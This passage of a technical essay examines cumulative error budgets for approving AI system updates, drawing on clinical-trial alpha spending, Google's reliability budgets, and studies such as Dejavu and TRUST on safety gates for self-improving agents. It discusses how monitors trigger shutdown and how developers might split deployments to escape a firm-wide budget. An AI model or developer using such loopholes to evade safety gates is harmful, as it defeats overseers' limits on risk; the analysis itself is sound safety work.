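A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports further tests. Eighteen classifiers screened random changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and none combined limited risk with continued improvement. Five other classifiers, which Scrivens trained on 300 examples each, also failed. Their false acceptance rates added up to between 41 and 60 over 200 steps.

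However, the researcher ran those five at fixed thresholds, where the rate of false acceptances stays roughly constant, so its sum over time is infinite for any imperfect classifier. These runs don't test the theorem, which is about thresholds that become stricter over time. A different gate, which learned from new data every 50 steps, failed in the opposite way by rejecting everything after step 42.

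The verifier accepted all 500 updates in its own test and none were unsafe, but those updates were about a thirtieth of the size of the ones given to the classifiers. It accepted no updates of that larger size. A developer who uses the verifier must therefore improve the system in very small steps.

Small steps can still add up if the developer checks the system again near the edge of the ball and draws a new ball around it. Scrivens used this method while training the 7.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 each triggered a full safety check with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts per check, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version was unsafe by that standard. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm and obstacles,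 one run in five accepted six unsafe updates out of 400.

Each new ball depends on a check that could pass an unsafe system by mistake. If that check uses a sample of prompts or tasks, it needs its own share of the error budget. The method can reduce the number of such tests, from 200 to 42 in the first language-model run, and so use up the budget more slowly. It removes the need for a budget only if every check is also a proof.

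### A system that keeps reapplying

The choice of schedule causes much of the damage from a shrinking allowance. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated a regulator that requires an AI system to pass a new audit each time it returns to service after a withdrawal. Each of the 5,000 simulated sequences had 24 audits of 400 tasks, and the regulator wanted a failure rate below 5%. At each audit, the system had a 70% chance of having an acceptable failure rate of 2% and a 30% chance of having an unacceptable rate of exactly 5%.

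The study compared halving with two other rules. A fixed reset tests at 5% every time, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice. Alpha-investing returns some allowance after each approval.

| Rule | Acceptable systems approved | Sequences with at least one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% |
| Fixed reset | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

If alpha halves at each audit, the first audit allows 11 failures in 400 tasks. By the 21st, the audit allows none, and an acceptable system has a 0.03% chance of completing all 400 tasks without a failure. From the 26th audit onward, a system could not pass even with no failures in 400 tasks.

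The false approvals under the other two rules are the mildest possible, because the unacceptable systems are right at the limit. deVadoss added this case after the first run, which had produced almost no false approvals to compare. Unacceptable systems failed 8% of the time in that run, and fewer than 0.1% of sequences had a false approval under any rule. Each rule approved about the same share of acceptable systems in both cases. A regulator who expects unacceptable systems to be clearly bad therefore has little to gain from halving. Alpha-investing also does not limit the chance of at least one false approval. It limits roughly the share of approvals that are false, which was 2.7% in the boundary case.

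The comparison leaves out slower schedules that give the same lifetime guarantee as halving. With the same audits and mix of systems, a regulator that spent δ/[k(k+1)] on audit k would approve about 35% of acceptable systems, and one that split δ equally over the 24 audits would approve about 59%. Under either schedule, the chance of any false approval in a sequence would be about 1%, similar to halving. If the regulator doubled each audit to 800 tasks, it would approve about 94% of acceptable systems with the equal split, the same share as with the fixed reset, and the chance of any false approval would still be below 5%.

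## What to do when the budget is spent

The designers of a clinical trial expect the error budget to run out. The final analysis uses whatever alpha is left, and if the result misses the critical value, the trial has failed. If the investigators then enrolled as many patients again and repeated the test at 5%, the overall false positive rate would be about 8%, because the second test isn't adjusted for the first. They can run a new trial with its own alpha, but they can't claim success at the original error rate by adding data to the failed trial or by pointing to another outcome that happened to look good.

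### The carvedilol dispute

The heart drug carvedilol was an unusually hard case for this rule. Its manufacturer tested it in four American trials of patients with heart failure. According to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*, the main outcome in three of the four was how well patients could exercise, and none of the three showed a significant improvement.

However, fewer patients died on the drug. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality in patients with chronic heart failure* (1996) combined the four trials and reported 31 deaths among 398 patients on placebo (7.8%) and 22 among 696 on carvedilol (3.2%). The monitoring board recommended stopping early because of this difference, but the investigators had not named total deaths as a primary or secondary outcome, so they had set aside no alpha for it.

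In May 1996 an advisory panel told the FDA not to approve carvedilol for heart failure. The panel reconsidered the drug in February 1997 and voted 8 to 2 in favour, as BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997) reported. By then a trial of 415 patients in Australia and New Zealand had finished. It too found no improvement in exercise, but the combined rate of death and hospital admission for heart failure was 26% lower on carvedilol. *More News on Carvedilol* presumes that this trial and a reanalysis of the American data changed the panel's mind. Sensible Medicine adds that the second panel had more clinicians.

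The FDA approved the drug that May. According to The Pharma Letter's *FDA clears SB's carvedilol for CHF*, the label covered slowing the disease, as measured by cardiovascular deaths, hospital stays for cardiovascular problems and changes to patients' other heart failure drugs. It did not include a reduction in deaths from all causes.

The statisticians Lloyd Fisher and Lemuel Moyé then argued about the case in a medical statistics journal. They set out the background together in *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (1999), and each wrote a separate article on whether the approval was right.

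Moyé thought it set a bad precedent. In Sensible Medicine's account, he compares alpha to a glassful of chances for a false positive. The exercise tests had used the whole glass, leaving none for deaths. Researchers who may switch to whichever outcome looks best will often pick one that improved by chance, and doctors will then prescribe useless drugs. Two other heart drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, had also shown large, unplanned reductions in deaths in their first trials, and larger trials did not confirm either result.

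Fisher defended the approval and argued that the usual rules of hypothesis testing should not settle such a case on their own. According to Sensible Medicine's summary, the investigators argued that the finding was important, large and statistically persuasive.

The death counts give a two-sided p-value of about 0.0006. This result would still have been significant if the investigators had planned to test 80 outcomes and divided a 5% alpha equally among them, so it was much stronger than what a search through a few outcomes usually produces. But no plan listed the outcomes that might have counted, so nobody can calculate the true false positive rate. Moyé's argument shows that this rate was unknown, but it doesn't show that the finding was probably false. The failures of vesnarinone and amlodipine are better evidence for doubt, although two cases chosen to make a point can't establish how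 often such surprising findings turn out to be wrong.

Later evidence supported carvedilol. Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Beecham/Roche Coreg* reports that a trial in more than 2,200 patients with advanced heart failure, which began in October 1997, stopped early because the drug improved survival. The panel could not have known this result when it voted.

The FDA made the opposite choice with Provenge, a treatment for prostate cancer. In one of the two trials submitted in 2006, the p-value for slowing the disease was 0.052, just above the limit of 0.049. The survival results looked much better, but the trials had no planned test for survival, and the FDA refused approval. The manufacturer then ran a larger trial with survival as the main outcome, obtained a p-value of 0.032, and won approval in 2010. The FDA's strictness led to sound evidence for the treatment, but it also kept a useful treatment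 from patients for about three years.

A later carvedilol trial shows that how alpha is divided can matter as much as its total. CAPRICORN tested the drug in 1,959 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Its steering committee originally chose deaths from any cause as the primary outcome. Partway through, according to *CAPRICORN*, the committee split the 5% alpha, giving 4.5% to a combined measure of deaths and cardiovascular hospital admissions and 0.5% to deaths alone. Many patients went to hospital with nonspecific chest pain, which diluted the combined measure, and it failed. Death rates were 12% on carvedilol and 15% on placebo (p = 0.03), which would have passed under the original plan but missed the new threshold. The FDA still approved the new use after its advisers considered other carvedilol trials and experience with similar drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's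 *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*.

In both carvedilol decisions the regulator relied on evidence from outside the failed test. A developer whose AI system narrowly fails an approval test could also appeal to evidence from outside the test. Approval would then rest on a judgement about all the evidence, and the test's intended error rate would no longer apply to it.

### Redesigning a trial before the end

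Investigators have more freedom if they act before the final analysis. In 2001 Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer showed how to change the rest of a trial without raising its overall error rate, even if the interim results prompted the change. Their conditional error principle has three steps:

1. Calculate the chance that a useless drug would still pass under the original plan, given the results so far. This is the conditional error.
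2. Redesign the rest of the trial in any way, for instance with more patients or different looks.
3. Make sure that a useless drug's chance of passing the redesigned part is no higher than the conditional error.

Suppose a trial will test a drug once, at the end, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, so the critical value is 1.96. Halfway through, the z-statistic is z₁. If z₂ is the statistic from the second half alone, the final value will be (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The drug passes if z₂ is at least 1.96 × √2 − z₁, or 2.77 − z₁.

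| z halfway through | z needed from the second half | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 3 | −0.23 | 59% |

Suppose z₁ is 1, and the investigators suspect that the drug works only half as well as they assumed when they planned for 90% power. If they are right, the drug has about a 27% chance of passing under the original plan. They could enrol four times as many patients as planned in the second half and test those patients alone at the 3.8% level, which would raise the chance to about 70%.

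For a useless drug, the average conditional error over all possible halfway results equals the original error rate of 2.5%. Replacing the rest of the trial with a new test whose error rate equals the conditional error leaves that average unchanged, so the overall error rate stays at 2.5%.

After a failed final analysis, the conditional error is zero because the original plan gives the drug no further chance to pass, so any extension would have to run at an alpha of zero. An AI developer who doubts that an approval test is large enough should likewise redesign it before the last result arrives.

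### Google's error budgets

Software engineers also use the term "error budget", for a count of actual failures. Google published an example policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). If a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed and receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget for those weeks is 1,000 failed requests.

If the service exceeds its budget, it keeps running, but the team halts all changes and new releases until it is back within its target. A freeze makes sense because new releases cause many of the failures, and pausing them gives the team time to work on reliability.

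The policy still allows urgent repairs and security fixes during a freeze. The team may also keep working on new features if a company-wide network problem used up the budget, or if another team's service did and that team has already frozen its own releases. Failures that affected no real users, such as those from a load test, get similar treatment. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget requires a written investigation. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

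The four-week window moves forward continuously. Suppose an outage uses up the budget by causing 1,000 failed requests in one day. Those failures drop out of the window 28 days later, and the whole budget is available again. Nobody has to decide whether to grant a new budget, and the team always has a reason to improve.

However, the policy doesn't limit the total number of failures. A service that used its full allowance in every window would fail 13,000 requests in a year and could continue forever. That is acceptable for web requests, since most users can try again. It would be a poor way to limit the risk of a catastrophe, because the risk keeps adding up, as it does under the monthly caps described earlier.

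The method also works only when failures are frequent enough to count. The file agent described earlier may wipe a customer's records only once in ten million tasks. If its developer waited for failures before reducing the budget, the budget would almost always look full.

### What happens to each AI budget

**The approval budget.** When the error budget for updates is spent, the developer can't adopt another update under the promised limit, so the current version stays in service. This resembles Google's freeze. In an endless series of updates, the allowance never quite reaches zero, but the developer is in the same position once the allowance is too small for an update to pass any practical test.

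A freeze limits further false approvals but doesn't make the incumbent safer. In the earlier bound on harm, δ + Nτ, the first term stops growing, but the second keeps growing with every task. Customers may also start using the system in new ways that its last approval test didn't cover.

The developer may then discover a serious fault in the incumbent and have no budget left to approve a repair. It could prepare for this by reserving part of the budget at the start for urgent fixes, say half a percentage point out of five. It could also remove the ability that causes the trouble. If a file agent is wiping records by deleting them, for example, the developer can block deletion and check that restriction without a statistical test. Or it could return to an earlier approved version, if that version met a fixed standard and the conditions of use haven't changed.

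When a harm budget is spent, the company has to stop the incumbent agent or switch its customers to a safer alternative to keep its promise, because the incumbent's tasks also use that budget. Suppose the file agent has a harm budget of 10% for the year, enough for a million tasks at the permitted rate, and customers use it twice as much as expected during general release. It completes its millionth task in week 34. If it keeps running at that pace until the end of the year, it adds up to nine more percentage points of risk.

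The company should also stop the agent before the budget reaches zero, because stopping carries its own risk. An agent that halts partway through moving files, for example, may leave some of them in neither place. The vehicle planner by Huang and colleagues subtracts the risk of an emergency stop from the budget in advance.

Suppose the same company has used up its false-alarm budget by week 40, and in week 41 the monitor records a sharp rise in blocked deletions. Ignoring the warning to keep its promise to limit false alarms would be absurd, since the budget exists to prevent needless shutdowns. Using up the budget means only that the company can no longer promise so few false alarms.

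The company could improve the monitor, or have an alarm trigger an investigation or a partial restriction before a full shutdown. It could also start a new allowance, as the board of the arrhythmia trial did when it continued with moricizine alone and set a new 5% alpha for harm. A rolling window like Google's suits this budget well, because a company can usually recover from a needless shutdown.

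### The cost of stopping

When a system stops, people may have to do the work in a slower or more expensive way. In a simulation, deVadoss examined when the added delay or expense outweighs the benefit of avoiding failures. Each simulated system had 2,000 tasks to do, and its failure rate rose from 2% to 20% after the first 1,000. A monitor tracked the results and, once it raised an alarm, switched the remaining tasks to a fallback, such as human workers, with a 1% failure rate. The fallback cost an extra f per task, measured in units of the harm from one failure.

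With f at 0.20, the averages over 2,000 simulated runs were:

| | Keep the AI system running | Switch to the fallback after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| Total loss, including the fallback's cost | 219.9 | 229.4 |

Switching avoided more than four-fifths of the failures and still made the total loss slightly larger. Each switched task avoids an average of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 failures. The fallback is worthwhile if it costs less than that. In general, the crossing point is

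f = p₁ − p_f,

where p₁ is the failure rate of the deteriorated system and p_f is the fallback's. With f at 0.15, switching reduced the total loss by 37.7.

A regulator who counts only failures would favour withdrawal in both cases. deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how often people used the fallback and what it cost. This evidence is synthetic, but the crossing point follows from simple arithmetic and would hold for a real system with the same rates and costs.

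The simulation treats every failure as equally bad. If a failure costs s, the crossing point becomes s(p₁ − p_f). Suppose a wiped set of records costs a customer $1 million, a faulty version of the file agent wipes records once in 100,000 tasks, and the fallback, people doing the same work by hand, almost never does. The fallback is then worthwhile if it adds no more than $10 to the cost of each task.

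When harm is irreversible, the operator has to change what triggers a stop as well as the size of s. The simulated monitor took an average of 55 tasks to detect the jump, which means about 11 failures at a 20% failure rate. If the first failure would be a permanent catastrophe, a monitor that relies on observed failures is useless. The operator has to stop before anything goes wrong, either on indirect warning signs or because the estimated risk has used up the budget.

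A catastrophe may also destroy everything the system and its successors could have achieved later, whereas an operator can usually end a pause. If waiting a few months would show whether the danger is real, stopping can be worthwhile even when the immediate loss from stopping exceeds the expected harm over those months. This argument is weaker if stopping could cause permanent harm. If a hospital switches off an AI system that detects sepsis, for example, patients may die whom the system would have saved.

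### Splitting one deployment into several

A developer that has spent its budget may be tempted to register the same system again under another name. Suppose the developer of the file agent splits the agent into ten products, one per industry, each with its own 5% error budget. If every product used its full budget and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false approval would be about 40%.

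To fix this, deVadoss proposes a single budget for the whole firm. The regulator sets the total α, and the firm gives each deployment a share wᵢα, where the weights wᵢ add up to no more than 1. The union bound again keeps the chance of any false approval across the firm to at most α, however the firm divides the budget. A firm with a 5% budget could give 3 percentage points to its most valuable product and divide the other 2 among the rest. The regulator doesn't need to know which products should get more, and the firm gains nothing by splitting a product into several.

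deVadoss acknowledges that the regulator needs to know which deployments belong to which firm. A developer might respond to a firm-wide budget by splitting into subsidiaries or licensing its model to nominally separate companies. If every firm gets the same 5% budget, a company with 200 products would have to give each an average of 0.025%, while a company with one product could give it the full 5%. And because each new firm brings another 5%, the budget doesn't limit the number of false approvals across the industry.

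### Will a developer stop alone?

A developer bears most of the burden of stopping, while many of the people whom stopping protects are strangers. In deVadoss's example, withdrawal is worthwhile for society up to a fallback cost of 0.19. A developer that bears all of that cost but only a tenth of the harm from each failure will want to withdraw only when the cost is below about 0.019.

When a developer withdraws a system, customers may switch to a rival's. If the rival's system fails more often than the withdrawn one, the withdrawal increases the number of failures.

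Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The revised policy separates the measures Anthropic intends to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

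Critics regard the change as a broken promise, made just when keeping the promise might have required a sacrifice. The company's argument still holds if its rivals are more dangerous and would take over most of the work during a pause. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The argument also does not account for the possibility that a pause would reduce total risky development, or make it easier for rivals and governments to agree to one.

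Other developers had already made their commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under such terms, developers can exhaust a risk budget without having to stop.

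These policies also rely mainly on capability thresholds and judgements about safeguards, so they contain no cumulative risk budget that could run out. A company can therefore dispute whether it has reached the stopping point, as well as whether it should stop there even if other companies don't.

An outside body could make stopping less dependent on the developer's choice. In deVadoss's proposal, approval expires automatically after a stated period or when a monitor raises an alarm. Anyone who kept operating the system would then be violating a duty already on file, so a court would not first have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. Similarly, a standard US airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the aircraft's owner keeps up the required maintenance.

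Cloud providers, app stores, payment companies and insurers could enforce the expiry by refusing to serve a system without a current approval. deVadoss leaves open who would supervise these companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also develop AI models, so each would sometimes have to cut off one of its own products.

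## Rules that return allowance after an approval

A developer can make the error budget last longer by using a rule that returns some allowance whenever an update passes. One kind of rule moves the allowance from a successful test to a later one and still limits the chance of ever making a false approval. Another kind adds new allowance after every approval, so the total can keep growing, but it limits only the share of approvals that are false.

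### Passing on a successful test's allowance

Plain spending uses part of the budget on every test. This wastes allowance on updates that are real improvements, because approving them can't be a false approval. *Online control of the familywise error rate*, by Jinjin Tian and Aaditya Ramdas, adapts an older method, the fallback procedure, to recover this allowance in an endless series of tests. In the simplest version of their online fallback, each test gets its usual share of the budget, plus the previous test's whole allowance if the previous update passed.

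The table compares the two rules for a 5% budget and the schedule δ/[k(k+1)].

| Test | Result | Allowance, plain spending | Allowance, online fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| 2 | pass | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 3 | fail | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 4 | pass | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | fail | 0.17% | 0.42% |

If every update passes, the allowance for test k is δ × k/(k+1), which rises towards the full 5%. At the tenth test it is 4.5%, a hundred times the allowance under plain spending. But a single failure loses all the allowance carried over so far, as happens at the third test in the table. A developer can reduce this risk by spreading a successful test's allowance over several later tests, as long as the total is no more than the original.

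The limit still holds when allowance is returned. Every update approved before the first false approval was a real improvement, so testing it could not have produced a false approval, and its allowance can safely move to the next test. When a useless update fails, its allowance is not returned. The allowances of all the useless updates tested up to the first false approval therefore add up to no more than δ. Each of them passes with probability at most its own allowance, so the chance of a first false approval is at most δ. As with plain spending, the tests may depend on one another.

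Nobody can tell a false approval from a sound one at the time, so the rule passes on the allowance from both. Allowance passed on after a false approval may lead to more false approvals, but it can't raise the chance of at least one, because one has already happened. The expected number of false approvals may be slightly higher than under plain spending. If every update is useless, it is about 0.051 instead of 0.05.

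Online fallback is never less powerful than plain spending with the same schedule, but in simulations by Tian and Ramdas it was hardly more powerful when real effects were scattered evenly through the series. Much of the returned allowance was lost on hypotheses with no real effect. The gain was noticeable only when the real effects were clustered at the start. Fallback can therefore help a developer a lot if most of its proposals are good, but it will help little if the developer tests many weak ideas between good ones.

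Tian and Ramdas also propose ADDIS-Spending, which was much more powerful in their simulations. It fixes each test's allowance in advance, but the amount it deducts from the budget depends on the p-value. If the developer sets the limits at 0.25 and 0.5, the method deducts four times a test's allowance when the p-value is between them and nothing otherwise. A useless update's p-value typically falls in that range a quarter of the time, so the average deduction equals the allowance. Good updates usually have p-values below 0.25, even when they narrowly fail, and clearly harmful ones usually have p-values above 0.5, so neither tends to reduce the budget. The method still limits the chance of any false approval, but it requires the tests to be independent, or dependent only on others close by in the series.

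### Dejavu

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) applied online fallback to controllers, such as those that steer robots. Developers often train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. A controller that stays within its safety limit in the simulator may exceed it in the real system, and testing it there could be dangerous. The paper's method, Dejavu, evaluates the new controller before it runs on the real system. Dejavu starts with an incumbent controller already known to be safe.

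1. **Record.** The incumbent operates the real system, and the developer records what happens.
2. **Propose.** The developer trains a candidate in the simulator without using those records, then freezes it.
3. **Reweight.** The developer estimates how much harm the candidate would have caused by giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate favours. Suppose the incumbent brakes half the time in some situation and the candidate would brake three-quarters of the time. Cases in which the incumbent braked then count 1.5 times, and the others count 0.5 times. Over a whole run, the weights for successive actions multiply.
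4. **Test.** From these estimates, the developer calculates an upper limit on the candidate's expected harm. The calculation uses a betting method like the e-process described earlier, so the developer can check the limit as often as necessary while new records arrive.
5. **Promote or refuse.** If the upper limit is within the permitted level, the candidate becomes the incumbent and the developer starts a new set of records. Otherwise the old incumbent stays, and the next candidate's test begins with the records already collected.

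Dejavu divides its lifetime budget into shares using the series δ/[k(k+1)] and releases one new share for each incumbent. That share must cover every candidate tested against that incumbent's records. The developer sets all those allowances before collecting any records, and the proof also includes the allowances for tests that never take place.

The developer therefore has to decide how much of each share to hold back in case the first candidate fails. Dejavu starts by holding back half, then adjusts that fraction according to how often candidates have failed. With a budget of 7.5%, the first test gets 1.88%. If the candidate fails, the next one gets 0.94%. If it passes, its 1.88% carries over to the first test against the new incumbent's records, bringing that test's total to 2.71%. If candidates keep passing, the allowance for each test rises towards 4.8%.

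The data needed is roughly proportional to ln(1/αₖ), as in the earlier examples. After nine promotions in a row, the tenth test has an allowance of 4.2%, compared with 0.07% under plain spending, so passing on the allowance cuts the minimum amount of data for that test by more than half.

The amount of data required also depends on how far the candidate's expected harm lies below the permitted level. When the estimates vary a lot from run to run, halving this margin quadruples the data required. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates with small margins, which slows approval but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

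Reusing records to test several candidates has a longer history in medical software. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) covers how to test successive versions of a model on the same dataset. Four of its six authors worked at the FDA. Earlier methods reported results only in coarse steps, to limit what a developer could learn about the test data, and divided the error rate among all the modifications the developer might try. Feng and colleagues note that this is too strict when most modifications are beneficial or very similar to one another, and their method adjusts for the similarity. According to Tangri and Calliess, the method also passes a successful test's allowance on to later tests.

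### Dejavu's benchmarks and assumptions

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 runs of each. The "real" system was a second simulation that differed from the one used for training. On the icy lake, for example, moves succeeded 50% of the time in training and 30% to 40% in the "real" version. The cost in the table counts unsafe steps, with later steps given less weight.

| Benchmark | What counts as unsafe | Cost limit | Average steps of real data used | Share of weight kept after the cap |
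|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | moving faster than 3.21 metres per second | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal, a robot that moves to a target | entering any of 16 hazard areas | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake, a walk across a 4 × 4 grid | stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

The researchers allowed a 7.5% chance of ever promoting an unsafe candidate, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first controller was unsafe. Dejavu stayed within this 10% limit on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar safety test was also safe but hardly improved. A method that learned directly in the real system earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the true rate is within 10%, because even if none had been unsafe, it could have been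 as high as 14%.

The last column of the table points to a more serious weakness. If a candidate behaves very differently from the incumbent, the weights for a whole run can become very large, so Dejavu caps them at about 2.7. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, in which case the share kept would be 1. When the cap applies, it can only lower the estimated cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is.

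On the running robot, the cap removed an average of 20% of the weight. If that loss were spread evenly over a run, the true cost could exceed the estimate by up to 20, four times the permitted level. The actual error was probably much smaller, because weights tend to reach the cap late in a run, when steps count for less. Still, the theorem adds little to the evidence of safety on this benchmark, which comes from the researchers' separate measurements of each promoted controller's true cost.

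Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent and that the real system doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems operate continuously in changing conditions. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, Dejavu limits only an average, so a controller that occasionally causes a disaster can pass unless the developer assigns disasters a high enough penalty.

### Alpha-investing as a ledger

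Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing* (2008), proposed a rule that creates new allowance after each success. The tester starts with some wealth and chooses how much of it to risk on each test. A failure costs slightly more than the test's error rate, and a success costs nothing and earns a fixed reward:

- if the update fails, wealth falls by αₖ/(1 − αₖ)
- if it passes, wealth rises by α, the limit the tester wants to keep.

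Suppose a developer sets α at 5%, starts with 4.75% and always risks half of its current wealth. The ledger below uses the same sequence of results as the earlier table.

| Test | Wealth before | Error rate of the test | Result | Change | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75% | 2.32% | pass | +5.00 | 9.75% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 4.65% | pass | +5.00 | 14.75% |
| 3 | 14.75% | 6.87% | fail | −7.38 | 7.38% |
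| 4 | 7.38% | 3.56% | pass | +5.00 | 12.38% |
| 5 | 12.38% | 5.83% | fail | −6.19 | 6.19% |

After five tests, the developer has more to spend than at the start. The error rates add up to 23%, so the rule doesn't keep the chance of a false approval below 5%, as deVadoss's simulated audits showed. A long series of failures would still exhaust the wealth, because this developer loses half of it each time.

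Alpha-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is

(expected number of false approvals) / (expected number of approvals + η).

Here η is a constant, usually 1 − α, that keeps the ratio meaningful when there are few approvals. With α at 5% and an average of 100 approvals, the limit allows about five false ones on average. If every update is useless, all approvals are false and the limit allows an average of 0.05, so the chance of any false approval is at most 5%.

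The deduction for failure limits false approvals. A useless update passes with probability αₖ, which adds αₖ to the expected number of false approvals. It fails with probability 1 − αₖ, and failure deducts αₖ/(1 − αₖ) from the wealth, so the expected deduction is also αₖ. The expected total deduction therefore covers the expected number of false approvals. Deductions can come only from the starting wealth and the 5% reward for each approval, so the expected number of false approvals can't exceed the starting wealth plus 5% of the expected number of approvals.

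The marginal false discovery rate is a ratio of two averages, so it can be low even when there is a high chance that every update a developer approves is bad. Suppose a process is equally likely to produce one approval, which is false, or 99 approvals, which are all sound. It averages half a false approval and 50 approvals, a ratio of about 1%. But half the time every approval is false, so the ordinary false discovery rate, which averages the share of approvals that are false, is 50%. Foster and Stine acknowledge that the marginal rate is the weaker criterion.

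### TRUST

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the average share itself. It is designed for AI agents that improve their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language model stays the same. The paper defines the false evolution rate as the expected share of accepted updates that lower the agent's true average score by at least a set tolerance. With the tolerance at 10 percentage points, an update that lowers the score by 9 points doesn't count as false.

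TRUST never refills its budget. Each test uses up a charge c, and with R updates already approved, the error rate for that test is

αₖ = c × (R + 1).

In the experiments, the permitted share was 30% and there were 30 rounds, so the default charge was 1% per round. At that charge, the first test has an error rate of 1%. The error rate rises to 5% for a test after four approvals and 10% for a test after nine.

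This works because each false approval is a smaller share of the total when there are more approvals. If R updates have already passed, the next approval is one of at least R + 1, so a false one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of false approvals. The chance of a false approval is at most c(R + 1), so the test adds at most its charge, c, to the expected share. The charges total at most 30%, so the false evolution rate is also at most 30%.

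Before each test, a language model adjusts how much of the allowance the test will use, assigning more to candidates that look promising. Bad advice can waste allowance but can't break the guarantee, because the amount is fixed before the test begins. In the one comparison that Gao and colleagues report, the final score was 44.9% with the model's advice and 43.8% without it, a gap smaller than either score's standard error.

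### What happened over 30 rounds

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other rules on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and a programming benchmark, APPS. They ran each comparison with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, for 30 rounds with five random seeds. Each benchmark had 200 tasks for deciding on updates and 300 separate tasks for measuring the results.

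The greedy rule in the table accepts any update that scores higher on the sampled tasks. PACE tests each update properly but has no budget across rounds. The last two rules are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which limits the chance of any false approval. The figures are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

| Rule | Gain in final score | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Real improvements accepted |
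|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | none accepted | 0% |

The third column uses a stricter standard than TRUST's guarantee, because it counts every accepted update that failed to raise the score. By that standard, TRUST cut the share of bad updates from 45.6% to 2.8%. Its errors came from two of the 30 runs. Under the greedy rule, the agent lost an average of 5 points from its best score at some stage of the run, and TRUST avoided these setbacks. The greedy rule still finished ahead in two of the six combinations, because it accepted far more of the real improvements and these sometimes outweighed its mistakes.

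Most of the reduction in errors came from testing updates properly, and PACE achieved that reduction without a budget across rounds. TRUST did better than PACE because it accepted more real improvements, which added about 2.4 points to the final score.

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total across all their runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that limits on the chance of any false approval are conservative in practice. But TRUST and the Statistical Gödel Machine also set different standards for an update. TRUST requires showing only that the update doesn't lower the score by 10 points or more, while the Statistical Gödel Machine, as its designers define it, requires proof of an improvement.

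The choice of test also matters. With 200 tasks, a single Hoeffding test at 5% requires an observed gain of about 17 points. Dividing the 5% equally among 30 rounds raises the requirement to about 25 points. This test would therefore have rejected most updates even without a lifetime budget. A fairer comparison would use the same test and tolerance under both kinds of limit.

The permitted share of 30% is also very loose, because it would allow nearly a third of accepted updates, on average, to lower the agent's performance by at least 10 points each. Error rates in the experiments were low, but a developer can't rely on the same margin on other tasks. The tolerance applies to each update separately, so small losses could also build up as bio-creep.

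The guarantee depends on a correction for using the same 200 tasks in every round. Updates may suit those tasks in particular, so TRUST requires stronger evidence when a task has already appeared. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek's model, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement when the correction was left out. The share was zero with a correction three times the standard size. Gao and colleagues offer no way to work out the right size from the data.

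### What e-processes add

Dejavu and TRUST use betting methods within each test and a separate rule to divide the allowance among tests. The separate rule is needed because an e-process lets a tester check the results at any time but doesn't provide allowance for testing another candidate.

In a clinical trial, unlike a spending function, an e-process needs no estimate of the total information the trial will collect, and the dates of the looks may depend on the results. For a 2.5% error rate, the investigators can stop whenever the e-process reaches 1/0.025, or 40. If it has reached only 25 at the planned end, they can enrol more patients and continue towards 40, whereas an ordinary trial would have failed permanently.

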